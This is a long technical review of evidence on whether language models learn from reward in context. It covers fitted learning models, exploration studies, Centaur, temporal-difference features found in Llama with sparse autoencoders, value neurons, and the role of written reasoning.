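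In one task, a machine that pays about \$18 always appears with one that pays about \$15, and a machine that pays about \$21 always appears with one that pays about \$24. Rewards run from roughly \$12 to \$39, so the \$18 and \$21 machines have absolute values of about 0.22 and 0.33 but relative values of 1 and 0. If the transfer phase offers these two machines, any learner with $\omega$ above 0.1 will prefer the worse one. The average fitted $\omega$ was 0.131 with the neutral prompt and 0.264 with the comparisons. At the average inverse temperature for transfer, about 11.3, a learner with these values would choose the \$18 machine 60 per cent of the time with the neutral prompt and 89 per cent with the comparisons.

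The comparisons raised the models' accuracy from 74.6 to 81.5 per cent in training but lowered it from 77.1 to 73.4 per cent in transfer. BIC favoured relative encoding in most conditions, with one task as the exception.

However, a candidate model with purely absolute values also reproduced some of the bias. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to its separate learning rates. A higher rate for confirming outcomes makes an agent repeat its earlier choices, which were mostly of the better option in each pair. Relative encoding matched the size of the bias more closely, but both models reproduced some of it, which shows that one parameter can account for effects produced by another.

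Hayes and colleagues also examined the activations of Gemma 7B, which was trained only on next-token prediction. With the neutral prompt, the difference in relative value significantly predicted the activity of 3 per cent of the units in the final layer, while the difference in absolute value predicted 19 per cent. When the prompt included the comparisons, the figures were 72 per cent for relative value and 2 per cent for absolute value. The prompt therefore changed which kind of value could be read from the activations, but the result doesn't show that Gemma learned the values through trial-by-trial updates.

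### Exploration and written reasoning

Neither set of learning rules represents uncertainty, so neither can detect exploration that seeks out little-known options. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used a Bayesian learner that tracks an estimate $Q_a$ for each option and its uncertainty $S_a$. It chooses option $a$ with a probability proportional to

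$$\exp\big(\beta\left[Q_a+\varphi S_a+\rho\,\mathbf 1(a\text{ was the last choice})\right]\big)$$

A positive $\varphi$ means directed exploration, as in UCB. A low $\beta$ means random exploration, and a positive $\rho$ means a tendency to repeat the last choice. Zhang and colleagues estimated these parameters with a hierarchical Bayesian method, which fits individuals and their group together. They compared choice models by how well each predicted left-out individuals instead of by BIC. In a recovery test, the estimated group averages of all three parameters were within 2 per cent of their true values.

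Versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek performed two tasks for which human data already existed. In the simpler task, a two-armed bandit with ten rounds, models that answered immediately showed more random and less directed exploration than people. Instructions to think out loud raised $\varphi$ and made choices less random. OpenAI's o3-mini, with its reasoning set to high, exceeded the human level of directed exploration.

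The other task had four arms whose average payouts drifted over 300 rounds. Written reasoning raised $\varphi$ for Gemini and DeepSeek here too, but $\varphi$ stayed negative, so these models still tended to avoid uncertain arms. Reasoning substantially reduced the models' regret, and the best reasoning models did better than UCB, Thompson sampling and a rule that explores at a fixed rate, but people had the lowest regret. Changing the sampling temperature had no systematic effect on the fitted parameters, so the differences probably didn't come from randomness in text generation.

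In a bandit, each choice both gathers information and earns a reward. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates these functions. In its task, one of four buttons shows red with probability 0.9, and the others show red or green equally often. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some of them temporarily unavailable, and then names the biased one. Only this final answer counts towards success. The optimal player succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games, and the human participants did so in about 61 per cent.

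Guiomar and colleagues measured how much success people and language models lost through poor sampling (sampling loss) and through poor use of the samples (inference loss). Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. People lost 1.5 points through sampling and 5.8 through inference, while models with extended reasoning lost 5.1 and 2.9. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain why sampling improved less, since the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote more tokens before sampling than before its final answer.

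Their behavioural model starts from the exact Bayesian posterior and distorts it. One parameter gives more weight in memory to early or recent evidence, and another, $\kappa_f$, controls how decisively the final answer follows the remembered evidence. After a single red from button A, the posterior for A is 0.375. With perfect memory and no other biases, a player with $\kappa_f=1$ names A with probability 0.375, and a player with $\kappa_f=3$ names it with probability 0.66. Extended reasoning generally moved memory closer to perfect accumulation and raised $\kappa_f$.

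The fitted model predicted held-out choices better than each player's choice frequencies did in all 38 combinations of player and condition. Its parameters could be recovered from simulated data, although the memory parameter was poorly determined for players who chose almost at random. But a language model could produce the same fit without computing a posterior. Up to a shared constant, the log-posterior for a button is a tally that adds 0.59 for every red and subtracts 1.61 for every green, and a player could keep that tally without representing any probabilities.

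### Why a good fit does not identify the mechanism

The Rescorla–Wagner rule has the same problem. Its value is a weighted sum of the starting value and the rewards, so an attention head could compute it directly from the record by giving older rewards less weight. The transformer's choices would then fit the rule perfectly, even if the transformer never computed a prediction error or stored a value from one trial to the next.

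In practice, the fit is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the true process is not among the candidate models by fitting their choice model to choices made by UCB, Thompson sampling and the fixed-rate exploration rule. The parameters were informative, since UCB received a large uncertainty bonus and Thompson sampling a low $\beta$. But all three algorithms also appeared to favour repeating their last choice, although none of them contains such a rule. They repeat choices only because their value estimates change slowly. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the parameters as a projection of behaviour onto a simpler model, which is safer than reading each parameter as part of the mechanism.

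The noise parameter is especially easy to misread. Schubert and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues both set the sampling temperature to zero, so a language model would give essentially the same answer each time it received the same prompt. The softmax rule still models these choices as random, so much of the fitted noise must reflect systematic influences that the rule omits, such as the letters on the machines. Hayes and colleagues did include one such influence, the order in which the prompt lists the options. Their fits imply that, on average, a model picks the first of two equally valued options 76 per cent of the time.

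The parameters also change with the prompt. With the weights unchanged, explicit comparisons doubled $\omega$, attributing plays to another player removed the asymmetry in learning rates, and instructions to reason raised $\varphi$. In earlier work, Hayes and colleagues nearly eliminated the relative-value bias by telling models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing. A fitted learning rate is therefore not a fixed property of the language model, and a fit from one prompt may fail to predict choices under another. This does not refute a reinforcement-learning mechanism, because people's learning rates also depend on how a task is framed.

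A fitted model can still guide the search for a mechanism, because it supplies trial-by-trial values or beliefs that researchers can look for in the activations. Researchers have used a Q-learning model fitted to Llama's choices in this way, and Guiomar and colleagues tried something similar with gpt-oss-20b. In one example game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring A. The activations moved towards those typical of choosing A under high reasoning effort but stayed near C under low effort, as the fitted model predicted. Guiomar and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They also defined the regions of activation space by gpt-oss-20b's choices, so any rule that predicted those choices well would have predicted much of the same movement.

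### Centaur and the problem of imitation

Fit is the weakest evidence of mechanism when a model has been trained to reproduce the behaviour in question. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. On participants it had not seen, the fine-tuned model's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the individual tasks. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57 for a person's actual choice.

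Centaur's predictions generalise beyond the experiments in Psych-101. That dataset contains a two-step task about spaceships but none about magic carpets, yet Centaur predicted people's choices in the carpet version better than a reinforcement-learning model fitted to the spaceship version (0.51 against 0.61, where lower is better). When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play the two-step task by itself, its runs ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, as people's do. They present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

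Yet this is what we would expect from a good imitator, whatever it computes. If people's choices fit a mixture of model-free and model-based learning, a network that reproduces those choices will fit the same mixture. The 2025 critique *Not Even Wrong* makes the related objection that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it comes with no proposed mechanism.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to show in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that Centaur's fit is not distinctive. They gave five general-purpose language models retrieved information about the two-step task. Without training on human choices, these models had negative log-likelihoods between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51.

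Two problems weaken this comparison. Binz and colleagues read Centaur's probabilities directly from the model, while Da Pelo and colleagues estimated theirs from 150 repeated answers at temperature zero. Variation between answers at that setting need not reflect the model's own probabilities. The retrieved material also included reward information about the current trial. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed it, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, barely better than guessing.

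They also score Centaur on the mechanisms that psychologists attribute to people in this task. They give it zero for incremental learning because its weights do not change during the experiment, but this criterion would exclude every in-context learner, including the small transformers whose layers provably carry out TD updates with fixed weights. They also give it zero for planning, arguing that a single forward pass contains no explicit representation of the transition probabilities. That claim is about Centaur's activations and cannot be verified from the architecture alone. The scores therefore do not establish that Centaur lacks a human-like mechanism.

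An unfamiliar task is a better test of whether fine-tuning gave Centaur a general human procedure for weighing evidence, because such a procedure should help there too. In the four-button task, Guiomar and colleagues found that Centaur models performed near chance and no better than comparable Llama models, with fitted parameters far from the human ones. An unfamiliar prompt format may partly explain this result. Rewriting the task in the style of Psych-101 could test that.

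## Temporal-difference signals inside large language models

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, used Q-learning to search for values and prediction errors inside Llama 3 70B, Meta's open 80-block transformer. They conclude that Llama solves reinforcement-learning problems in context by TD learning, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

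### Choices in a two-step task

In the first task, Llama chose left or right, which led to a state called Apple or one called Orange and earned no points. It then chose left or right again and received points. Unlike the psychologists' two-step task, this version had no rare transitions, and the same two moves always earned the same number of points. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random moves in the first seven episodes of each run to help it explore. It scored significantly above chance and often found the best pair of moves. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama performed near chance, so the later analyses cover only the larger model.

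Demircan and colleagues compared three models of Llama's choices. Q-learning fit best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2729 (lower is better), followed by a reward-only model at 2864 and a model that repeats frequent past choices at 5745.

The reward-only model is Q-learning with a discount factor of zero. Both models learn the same values for the second move, because the episode ends there and no later value remains to be discounted. For the first move, the reward-only model learns no difference in value between the options, since neither gives an immediate reward. The difference of 135 must therefore come mostly from the first move. Spread over the 2,300 first moves that Llama itself chose, it corresponds to predicting the actual move with a typical probability of about 0.53 instead of 0.5. This is good evidence that later rewards influenced the first move, but the influence that Q-learning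 captures is small.

The repetition model was a weak baseline. Random guessing would score about 3,200 on the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, and a repetition model with adjustable strength could always match that by setting the strength to zero. Monte Carlo and model-based learners would have been more informative comparisons, because both can also credit the first move with a later reward. Suppose Apple leads to a reward of 9 or 0, depending on the second move, and Orange leads to 6 or 5. After random play, Monte Carlo estimation values Apple at 4.5 and Orange at 5.5, so it ranks Orange higher. Q-learning values each first move by the best available next move, so it ranks Apple higher, as a model-based planner would.

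### The feature in block 34

Demircan and colleagues looked for prediction errors inside Llama by training a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of every block. The training data were 18,000 activation vectors recorded just before Llama's choices. These came from the basic task and from two variants in which the rewards or the transitions changed halfway through. They included the variants because such changes cause large TD errors.

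The best match was a feature in block 34 whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the Q-learner's TD error, so the two signals share about a third of their variance. Both jumped at similar moments, such as after an unexpected reward or transition. With so many vectors, chance is unlikely to explain the match, even after a search through 80 blocks. But the target signal was not fully independent of the activations. Demircan and colleagues averaged the TD error over the last four transitions, a window they chose partly because it matched Llama's representations well.

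Before each choice, they then replaced the output of block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with the feature set to zero. Llama earned significantly less, and Q-learning described its choices less well. When they instead removed the feature in the same block with the lowest correlation to the TD error, Llama's choices did not become less like Q-learning. This makes it unlikely that reconstruction errors caused these effects.

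A second intervention made the feature strongly negative. The 2024 preprint describes this as clamping the feature by a value of −10, while the published version (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as scaling by −10. Afterwards, Llama's activations correlated much more weakly with both Q-values and TD errors. Multiplying the feature by −10 would reverse its contribution and make it ten times as large. Such an unusual input could disrupt many later computations, including some unrelated to TD learning.

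The interventions still show that Llama's choices depend on something this feature carries. Their main weakness is the control, a feature with almost no correlation to the TD error. Such a feature may also be rarely active or irrelevant to the task, in which case removing it would do little whether or not Llama uses TD errors. A fairer control would be as active as the TD feature and carry other task information, such as the latest reward.

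### Reward, surprise and prediction error

A feature that tracks rewards or surprise could pass many of the same tests. The table below shows three cases in which the final move earns 6 points after different histories.

| Expected payout | Actual payout | Size of surprise | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | +6 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

A reward feature would respond equally in all three cases, and a surprise feature equally in the last two. Only a TD-error feature would distinguish all three. Researchers could put these histories into prompts that end with the same sentence and compare the activations. A sparse-autoencoder feature's activation cannot be negative, so negative errors would have to appear as a drop below one feature's positive resting level or as activation of a second feature.

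Removing a feature does not settle whether the model uses TD learning, because every reinforcement learning algorithm needs rewards. If the feature in block 34 carried recent rewards, removing it would also impair a Monte Carlo or model-based learner. The comparison with a reward-only learner doesn't settle it either, because that learner's prediction error equals the TD error at the second move.

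Even a confirmed TD-error feature would leave part of the mechanism unexplained. In the linear-attention construction, each layer revises the value estimates using the errors of all past transitions. Demircan and colleagues instead compared Llama with an agent that revises its values after each step of the task. They did not test whether an error in one block produces the corresponding change in value in a later block.

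### Predicting another agent's moves

In the second task, Llama read the records of 50 Q-learning agents and predicted their next moves rather than acting itself. Each agent was learning to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5×5 grid, and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move.

Llama's predictions improved as the record grew. To check that it used the rewards, Demircan and colleagues replaced them with random values of +1 and −1 while leaving the moves unchanged, and the predictions got worse. Removing the rewards made no difference while the agents were exploring but hurt the predictions later. Reversing the sign of every reward had a smaller effect than removing them. Reversed rewards still distinguish the goal from every other place, but they make it the worst place to go. Llama may therefore have used the rewards partly as a clue to where the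 agent was heading, without treating them as something to maximise.

The autoencoders again contained features that tracked the agent's Q-values and TD errors. Demircan and colleagues selected four TD features, one in each of four blocks from block 40 onwards, all with correlations of at least 0.75. Setting all four to zero significantly worsened Llama's predictions and weakened its activations' correlations with Q-values and TD errors. Removing the least correlated features in the same blocks had very little effect on the predictions.

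The higher correlations are partly a result of the task. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a square one step from the goal is worth 1 to an agent that has learned the best route, and squares two, three and four steps away are worth about 0, −1 and −2. The value is almost exactly two minus the distance, and Llama's prompt stated the agent's coordinates at every step. A feature for the distance to the goal would correlate strongly with the learned values even if Llama had never computed a value from rewards. Demircan and colleagues also compared Llama's features with a Q-learner trained on the random rewards and found lower correlations, but this does not exclude the distance explanation, because random rewards produce values unrelated to distance.

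The task also has the same problem as Centaur, because a model can predict a Q-learner well without learning the way a Q-learner does. The first task is better evidence about Llama's own learning, although its correlations were lower.

### A graph without rewards

The third task had no rewards. Llama read 401 words generated by a random walk on a graph of 15 nodes, each named by an arbitrary word, and predicted the next word at each step. The graph had three communities of five nodes, with a few links between them. Every node had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25 per cent. Llama reached about that level after 100 steps and averaged 24.3 per cent.

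Demircan and colleagues used this task to look for the successor representation, a table of how often an agent can expect to visit each state in the future, with later visits discounted:

$$M(s,s')=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1(s_t=s')\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

In the two-state chain from the earlier illustration of the TD construction, with $\gamma=0.9$, the row for $s_1$ is $(1,0.9)$ and the row for $s_2$ is $(0,1)$. Multiplying the table by the rewards for leaving $s_1$ and $s_2$ (0 and 1) gives their values (0.9 and 1).

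TD learning can estimate this table without rewards, by treating a visit to each state as if it were a reward. The error is then a vector with one entry for every state:

$$\delta_t=\mathbf 1_{s_t}+\gamma M(s_{t+1},:)-M(s_t,:)$$

where $\mathbf 1_{s_t}$ has a one for the current state and zeros elsewhere.

Llama's activations reflected more than each node's immediate neighbours. Across successive blocks, their geometry came to resemble that of the successor representation. From about block 20 onwards, a linear classifier could identify the nodes that connect different communities, although Llama did not need this information to predict the next word. The best autoencoder features had a correlation of 0.62 with the successor representation, compared with 0.49 for a table of one-step transition probabilities. Among the learning signals, the correlation was 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for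 a surprise signal based on the transition table. A similarity measure that did not use the autoencoders gave the same ranking.

The first comparison supports the claim that Llama represents the graph over several steps, but it does not show that Llama learned this by TD. If $P$ contains the transition probabilities, the successor representation equals

$$M=I+\gamma P+\gamma^2P^2+\dots$$

so a learner that counts transitions can calculate it without any TD errors. The model-based rival in this study stopped at $P$, which made it easier to beat.

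Comparing the TD error with surprise is the study's most direct test of whether a simpler signal could explain Llama's features. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because only the TD error contains the marker $\mathbf 1_{s_t}$ for the current node, so a feature that only identifies the current word could correlate with the TD error. Subtracting this marker from the TD error before comparing it with Llama's features would be a better test.

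When Demircan and colleagues removed the best TD feature, in block 64, accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. Guessing among the 15 words would give 6.7 per cent, so Llama kept about 70 per cent of its advantage over guessing. Removing the feature also distorted the community structure in block 65 and lowered the correlations with the successor representation, but the correlations with the TD error recovered quickly in later blocks. Llama either has other copies of this information or can compute it again, so the feature is probably one of several contributors.

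### Copying as a rival explanation

Later work on similar graph tasks offers an explanation that doesn't involve prediction errors. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B random walks over grids and rings of familiar words. As the context grew, the arrangement of the model's word representations came to match the graph. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* replicated this effect, but for some combinations of model and graph the structure appeared early and then degraded.

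In March 2026, a blog post by Arditi argued that induction heads explain the result. An induction head is an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current word and copies what came next. If "horse" has been followed by "cake", "gift", "wall" and "sock", a set of these heads can predict those four words, which is all the task of Demircan and colleagues requires. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this explanation to sequences whose transitions depend on a hidden context. It reports that other heads match longer chains of preceding tokens, so that induction heads can copy from places with a similar history. These heads learn which earlier tokens to attend to without needing an estimate of value.

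In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a context that mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring. When the mix was equal, they could recover the two graphs from separate directions in the model's activations, which they consider hard to explain by local copying. They also added the average difference between grid and ring activations to the model's activations in a ring context, which moved its predictions 45 per cent of the way towards the grid. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

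Some of their other evidence is weaker. They copied the activation at the last token from a grid prompt into a ring prompt and found that doing this at late layers transferred almost all of the preference for the grid. But by that stage the activation largely determines the output, so copying it also copies the prediction. The effect extended to grid links absent from the ring prompt, but those links may have appeared in the grid prompt, where an induction head could have copied them. One measure of how closely the geometry matches the graph, on which lower is better, also worsened from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 in long ones, with a reported uncertainty of 0.076.

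Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inferred structure operate together. Their experiments do not measure TD errors, so their conclusion, even if right, does not favour TD over transition counting. Demircan and colleagues ask whether induction heads could produce the representations they found. A direct test would be to disable those heads in the 70B model and check whether the TD features remain. The reward tasks would need their own version of this experiment, since copying past moves is not enough to find the best move.

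The Llama result is two years old and comes from one model, with autoencoders trained separately for each task. Demircan and colleagues leave replicating it in other language models and developing more general autoencoders to future work.

### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou used the vocabulary of reward for a different kind of signal in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, first published in February 2026. They looked for "value neurons" in models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Gemma families, where a neuron is a single coordinate of the model's hidden state.

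Xu and colleagues trained a small network, the value probe, to predict from these coordinates whether the model would solve a problem. They trained it by TD, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then removed the coordinates the probe weighted least. Fewer than 1 per cent of the coordinates were enough to predict success about as well as the full set, even before the model began its answer.

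The predictions are useful but only modestly accurate. Xu and colleagues report the probability that a solved problem receives a higher score than an unsolved one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicted success better than value neurons did on both benchmarks. Part of the signal may therefore be a general estimate of the problem's difficulty.

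A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 75.2 per cent of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark. Setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one early layer to zero reduced this to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Removing the same number of random neurons left accuracy between 73.4 and 77.0 per cent. In a later revision, Xu and colleagues also removed other coordinates known to have a large influence on language models. The most damaging of these controls lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points in layer 2, where removing value neurons lowered it by 38.2.

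The damage shows that these coordinates matter, but it is too broad to show that they represent value. A model that lost only its estimate of success should misjudge its chances but still be able to do mathematics. An accuracy of 1.2 per cent suggests that the intervention broke much more than that estimate. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and mention large activation magnitudes as a possible confound. They also credit Nell Watson with an independent pre-registered replication but do not give its results.

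The term "dopamine neurons" here refers to coordinates that track changes in expected success during reasoning. If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 0.3 to 0.8 after a key step, the TD error is about 0.5. In the revised version of the paper, a probe's predictions of these errors had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with errors estimated by sampling, in the same 7-billion-parameter model. Across three models, using such a probe to choose among four candidate continuations at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for random choice.

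Neither kind of neuron is evidence that a language model learns values from rewards in its context, because the prompt contains a mathematics problem but no rewards. Xu and colleagues use the rewards to train the probe, outside the language model. The model's prediction of success could come entirely from pretraining, which may have taught it which problems it tends to get right. In a bandit task, the model has no basis for valuing an option called F until F's rewards appear in the context, and changing those rewards should change the value it assigns.

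A TD learner uses each error to revise an earlier estimate, but a dopamine neuron in the model could respond when a solution starts to go well without changing any estimate the model will use again. Researchers could test for learning by giving the model the same problem after different records of success and failure on similar problems, then checking whether the value neurons' activity depends on the record.

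Xu and colleagues also compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. They selected the top 1 per cent of value neurons in the original model and in each of two trained versions. The neurons shared by the original and each trained version made up 28 to 29 per cent of the union of the two sets, compared with 0.5 per cent expected by chance. Much of the signal therefore seems to exist before a model receives any reinforcement learning on such problems.

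## What carries over from small trained transformers to large language models

The exact results on in-context reinforcement learning come from transformers with a few layers, trained on random chains, bandits or mazes, whereas large language models have dozens of layers and learn mostly from text. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) gives the most direct argument that the results should still carry over. With the weights fixed, any improvement must come from the context. Memorising the training tasks cannot explain the improvement, because the networks of Laskin and colleagues also improved on bandits whose best arms were the opposite of those in training. *Reward Is Enough* concludes that the forward pass must implement some reinforcement-learning algorithm.

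There is further evidence for transfer to language models. Small networks reached the same TD weights whether they trained on TD errors or on Monte Carlo returns, so the solution does not depend on one objective. Algorithm distillation trains a network only to predict the next action in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. Llama also contains features that track TD errors. But the argument in *Reward Is Enough* establishes only that there is an algorithm in Laskin and colleagues' broad sense, and four differences between small networks and language models could change which algorithm it is.

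### Text prediction and later fine-tuning

A network trained on value error has to use the rewards, whereas a text predictor can often do well by repeating whatever has been frequent. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* tested for this tendency in ten-armed bandits, using random histories that ended with up to 100 repetitions of one action. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, regardless of its rewards. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it mostly chose greedily instead.

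The paper attributes the frequency bias to supervised pretraining, because networks that learn by imitation show a similar bias. That is plausible, but the difference between the two Gemma models shows that pretraining on text does not always produce a strong frequency bias.

Fine-tuning changes the strategy again. Reinforcement learning made the Gemma models explore more, though still less than they should. In *When Greedy Wins*, Qwen 2.5 models that learned from reward transferred to new kinds of bandit more reliably than models that learned from written UCB calculations. The training program in that paper computes a TD error for every token the model generates and uses these errors to change the weights, so they are not evidence that the model itself computes TD errors from the rewards in its prompt.

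### Rewards as words and digits

Wang and colleagues give the reward its own row in the prompt, and *Beyond Linear Attention* does the same, so the first layer can use the reward immediately. A language model may instead receive a reward of −0.5 as several tokens. It then has to combine the sign and digits into a number and connect that number with the right action before it can compute a prediction error.

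How much feedback in words lowers performance is unclear, because the evidence is behavioural. *TextBandit* (2025) gave four models bandit feedback in words and removed their written reasoning. The reported rates of choosing the best arm ran from 25.4 per cent for Phi-2 to 89.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B, while the larger Qwen3-8B reached only 37.5 per cent. These rates are exactly proportional to the total rewards, so they may be reward rates instead. The differences under one format show that the choice of model matters a great deal. Measuring the effect of the format would require giving the same model the same bandit in words and in numbers.

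Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, varied what the reward depended on in a simulated film-recommendation task. When the reward was a linear function of numbers, LinUCB did best, with a regret of 36.6. When the reward depended on features of the text, their best language-model method had a regret of 2.6, against 10.2 for LinUCB. In that method, the language model repeatedly predicts each option's reward, and ordinary code outside the model applies the UCB rule by adding the standard deviation of the predictions to their mean.

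### Tasks the model may recognise

A language model can also choose well by using prior knowledge about the options. For example, a bandit prompt in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) states that the payouts of two arms are related to their names and asks the model to guess from the names which arm is better. A good first choice in this task involves no learning from reward.

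Researchers could measure the influence of names by swapping them while keeping the payouts. Suppose the names lead a Bayesian learner to expect payout rates of 0.8 and 0.2, each with the weight of ten observations, but the true rates are the reverse. After $n$ typical pulls of each arm, its estimates are

$$\frac{8+0.2n}{10+n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2+0.8n}{10+n}$$

These are equal at $n=10$, so the learner needs more than ten pulls of each arm to change its preference. A model that relied only on the names would never change it.

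Even with neutral names, a model may recognise the *kind* of task and follow a memorised method. Explanations of bandits and UCB are common in text, and 87 per cent of Gemma 2's written rationales in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* were correct. A model that follows such a method will also succeed when the best arms are reversed, because the method does not specify which arm is best. Success on the reversed bandits therefore rules out memorised answers but not a memorised method. The small networks trained on value error had no description of a method to memorise.

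### How far 80 layers can carry a value

Depth limits the TD account more precisely. Suppose each layer performs one full value update, replacing every state's estimate with its average reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If $V$ contains the values that the record implies, the largest error after $l$ layers satisfies

$$\|V_l-V\|_\infty\le\gamma^l\,\|V_0-V\|_\infty$$

The table shows how much of the initial error can remain.

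| Layers | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8% | 79% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 80 | 0.02% | 45% |

With 80 layers, as in Llama 3 70B, the error almost disappears at a discount of 0.9, but nearly half of it can remain at 0.99. Reducing the error to 1 per cent of its initial size at 0.99 would take 459 layers.

This calculation is idealised. A real model needs some layers to read the rewards and to produce text, so 40 updates may be more realistic than 80, and each may be smaller than a full update. But $\gamma^l$ is a worst case. If every episode ends within two moves, as in the task that Llama played, two full updates are enough at any discount. The limit matters when rewards arrive many steps after the choices that led to them, but experiments on language models have mostly used short tasks.

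A model may also combine several transitions in one layer. If each layer covered five, 80 layers would leave at most 1.8 per cent of the error at a discount of 0.99. Repeated doubling would be faster still. With $\hat P$ as the matrix of estimated transition probabilities,

$$\sum_{j=0}^{2^k-1}(\gamma\hat P)^j=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\left(I+(\gamma\hat P)^{2^i}\right)$$

so $k$ rounds of doubling cover $2^k$ transitions. Nine rounds cover 512 and leave at most 0.6 per cent. But the model would have to compute where several steps lead, which makes this a model-based calculation and not a series of one-step TD updates. The depth limit is therefore an objection to one-step TD in long tasks, not to in-context reinforcement learning in general.

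Generating text also removes the limit, because each new token brings another forward pass that can build on earlier ones. At one update per token, 459 updates would take 459 tokens. gpt-oss-20b, which has only 24 layers, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each sampling choice at high reasoning effort in the four-button task of Guiomar and colleagues.

### Tallies in the model's own text

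A model that writes "arm 1: 3 wins in 4 pulls" has run part of the algorithm in its text, and later forward passes can use that tally instead of the original record. An account of what each layer computes then describes only one pass, and the activations before the choice may contain a total that the model computed hundreds of tokens earlier.

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) studied such tallies in seven open models. The models saw one letter per turn, then named which of two target letters had appeared more often. A running difference between the two counts solves the task, just as it would show which of two equally tried arms had won more often. When the models answered directly, their probabilities for the correct answer were mostly no better than guessing, and the last few letters had far too much influence. When they reasoned first, letters at every position had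 nearly equal influence.

Among the original letters, the final answer still attended mostly to the first and last. In the reasoning traces that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went through the letters again and wrote down counts, and the answer attended to those counts. This suggests that the models lacked a total until they wrote one down. But Xue and colleagues did not probe the activations for a running count, so the models may have already had one and used it badly.

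Feedback did not teach the models to count directly. They played ten games in one conversation and were told after each whether their answer was right, but their direct answers became more confident and less accurate. The last letter influenced those answers even more than before. The conversation grew longer with each game, which may have caused some of the decline.

These results are the best evidence against transfer from small transformers to large language models. A batch TD layer adds up errors from the whole record and gives each transition the same weight wherever it occurs. When the language models answered directly, they failed at a simpler sum. Fitting the Rescorla–Wagner rule to their answers would also make their bias towards recent letters look like a high learning rate, even though the letters carried no reward.

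Guiomar and colleagues found a similar dependence on written reasoning. Models with extended reasoning improved by an average of 40 percentage points from games with 2 samples to games with 15. Judging by their comparisons, models that answered with a single token improved by only about 3 points. The two groups contained different models, but GPT-5 also did better with extended reasoning than without it. After 15 samples, the button it finally chose had an average posterior probability of 80 per cent with extended reasoning and 52 per cent without.

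The case against transfer may not hold for larger models, which may add up evidence more reliably without writing it out. The models Xue and colleagues tested use at most 12 billion parameters per token. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version learned a two-step task on which the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

Written reasoning affects exploration as well as counting. The Gemma 2 models tried only about 25 per cent of the arms in ten-armed bandits without it, while the two larger versions tried 65 per cent with it. This agrees with the rise in directed exploration that Zhang and colleagues measured. But the network still converts the text into an action, and Gemma 2 acted greedily in 64 per cent of the cases where its rationale was correct.

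In *When Greedy Wins*, even less of the algorithm runs inside the forward pass. Ordinary code computes each arm's pull count and average reward and puts them in the prompt, and the models that learned from demonstrations write out the UCB scores. Each forward pass only has to help with the arithmetic or compare the results. Because the prompt already contains the pull counts, finding them in such a model's activations would not show that it had learned to count.

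### Whether changing the text changes the choice

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, edited the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid with a key and a locked door. They combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, then made the model choose immediately. It gave the action that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action that matched the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-choice action always changed the choice when the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and changed it in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed 9.6 per cent of choices.

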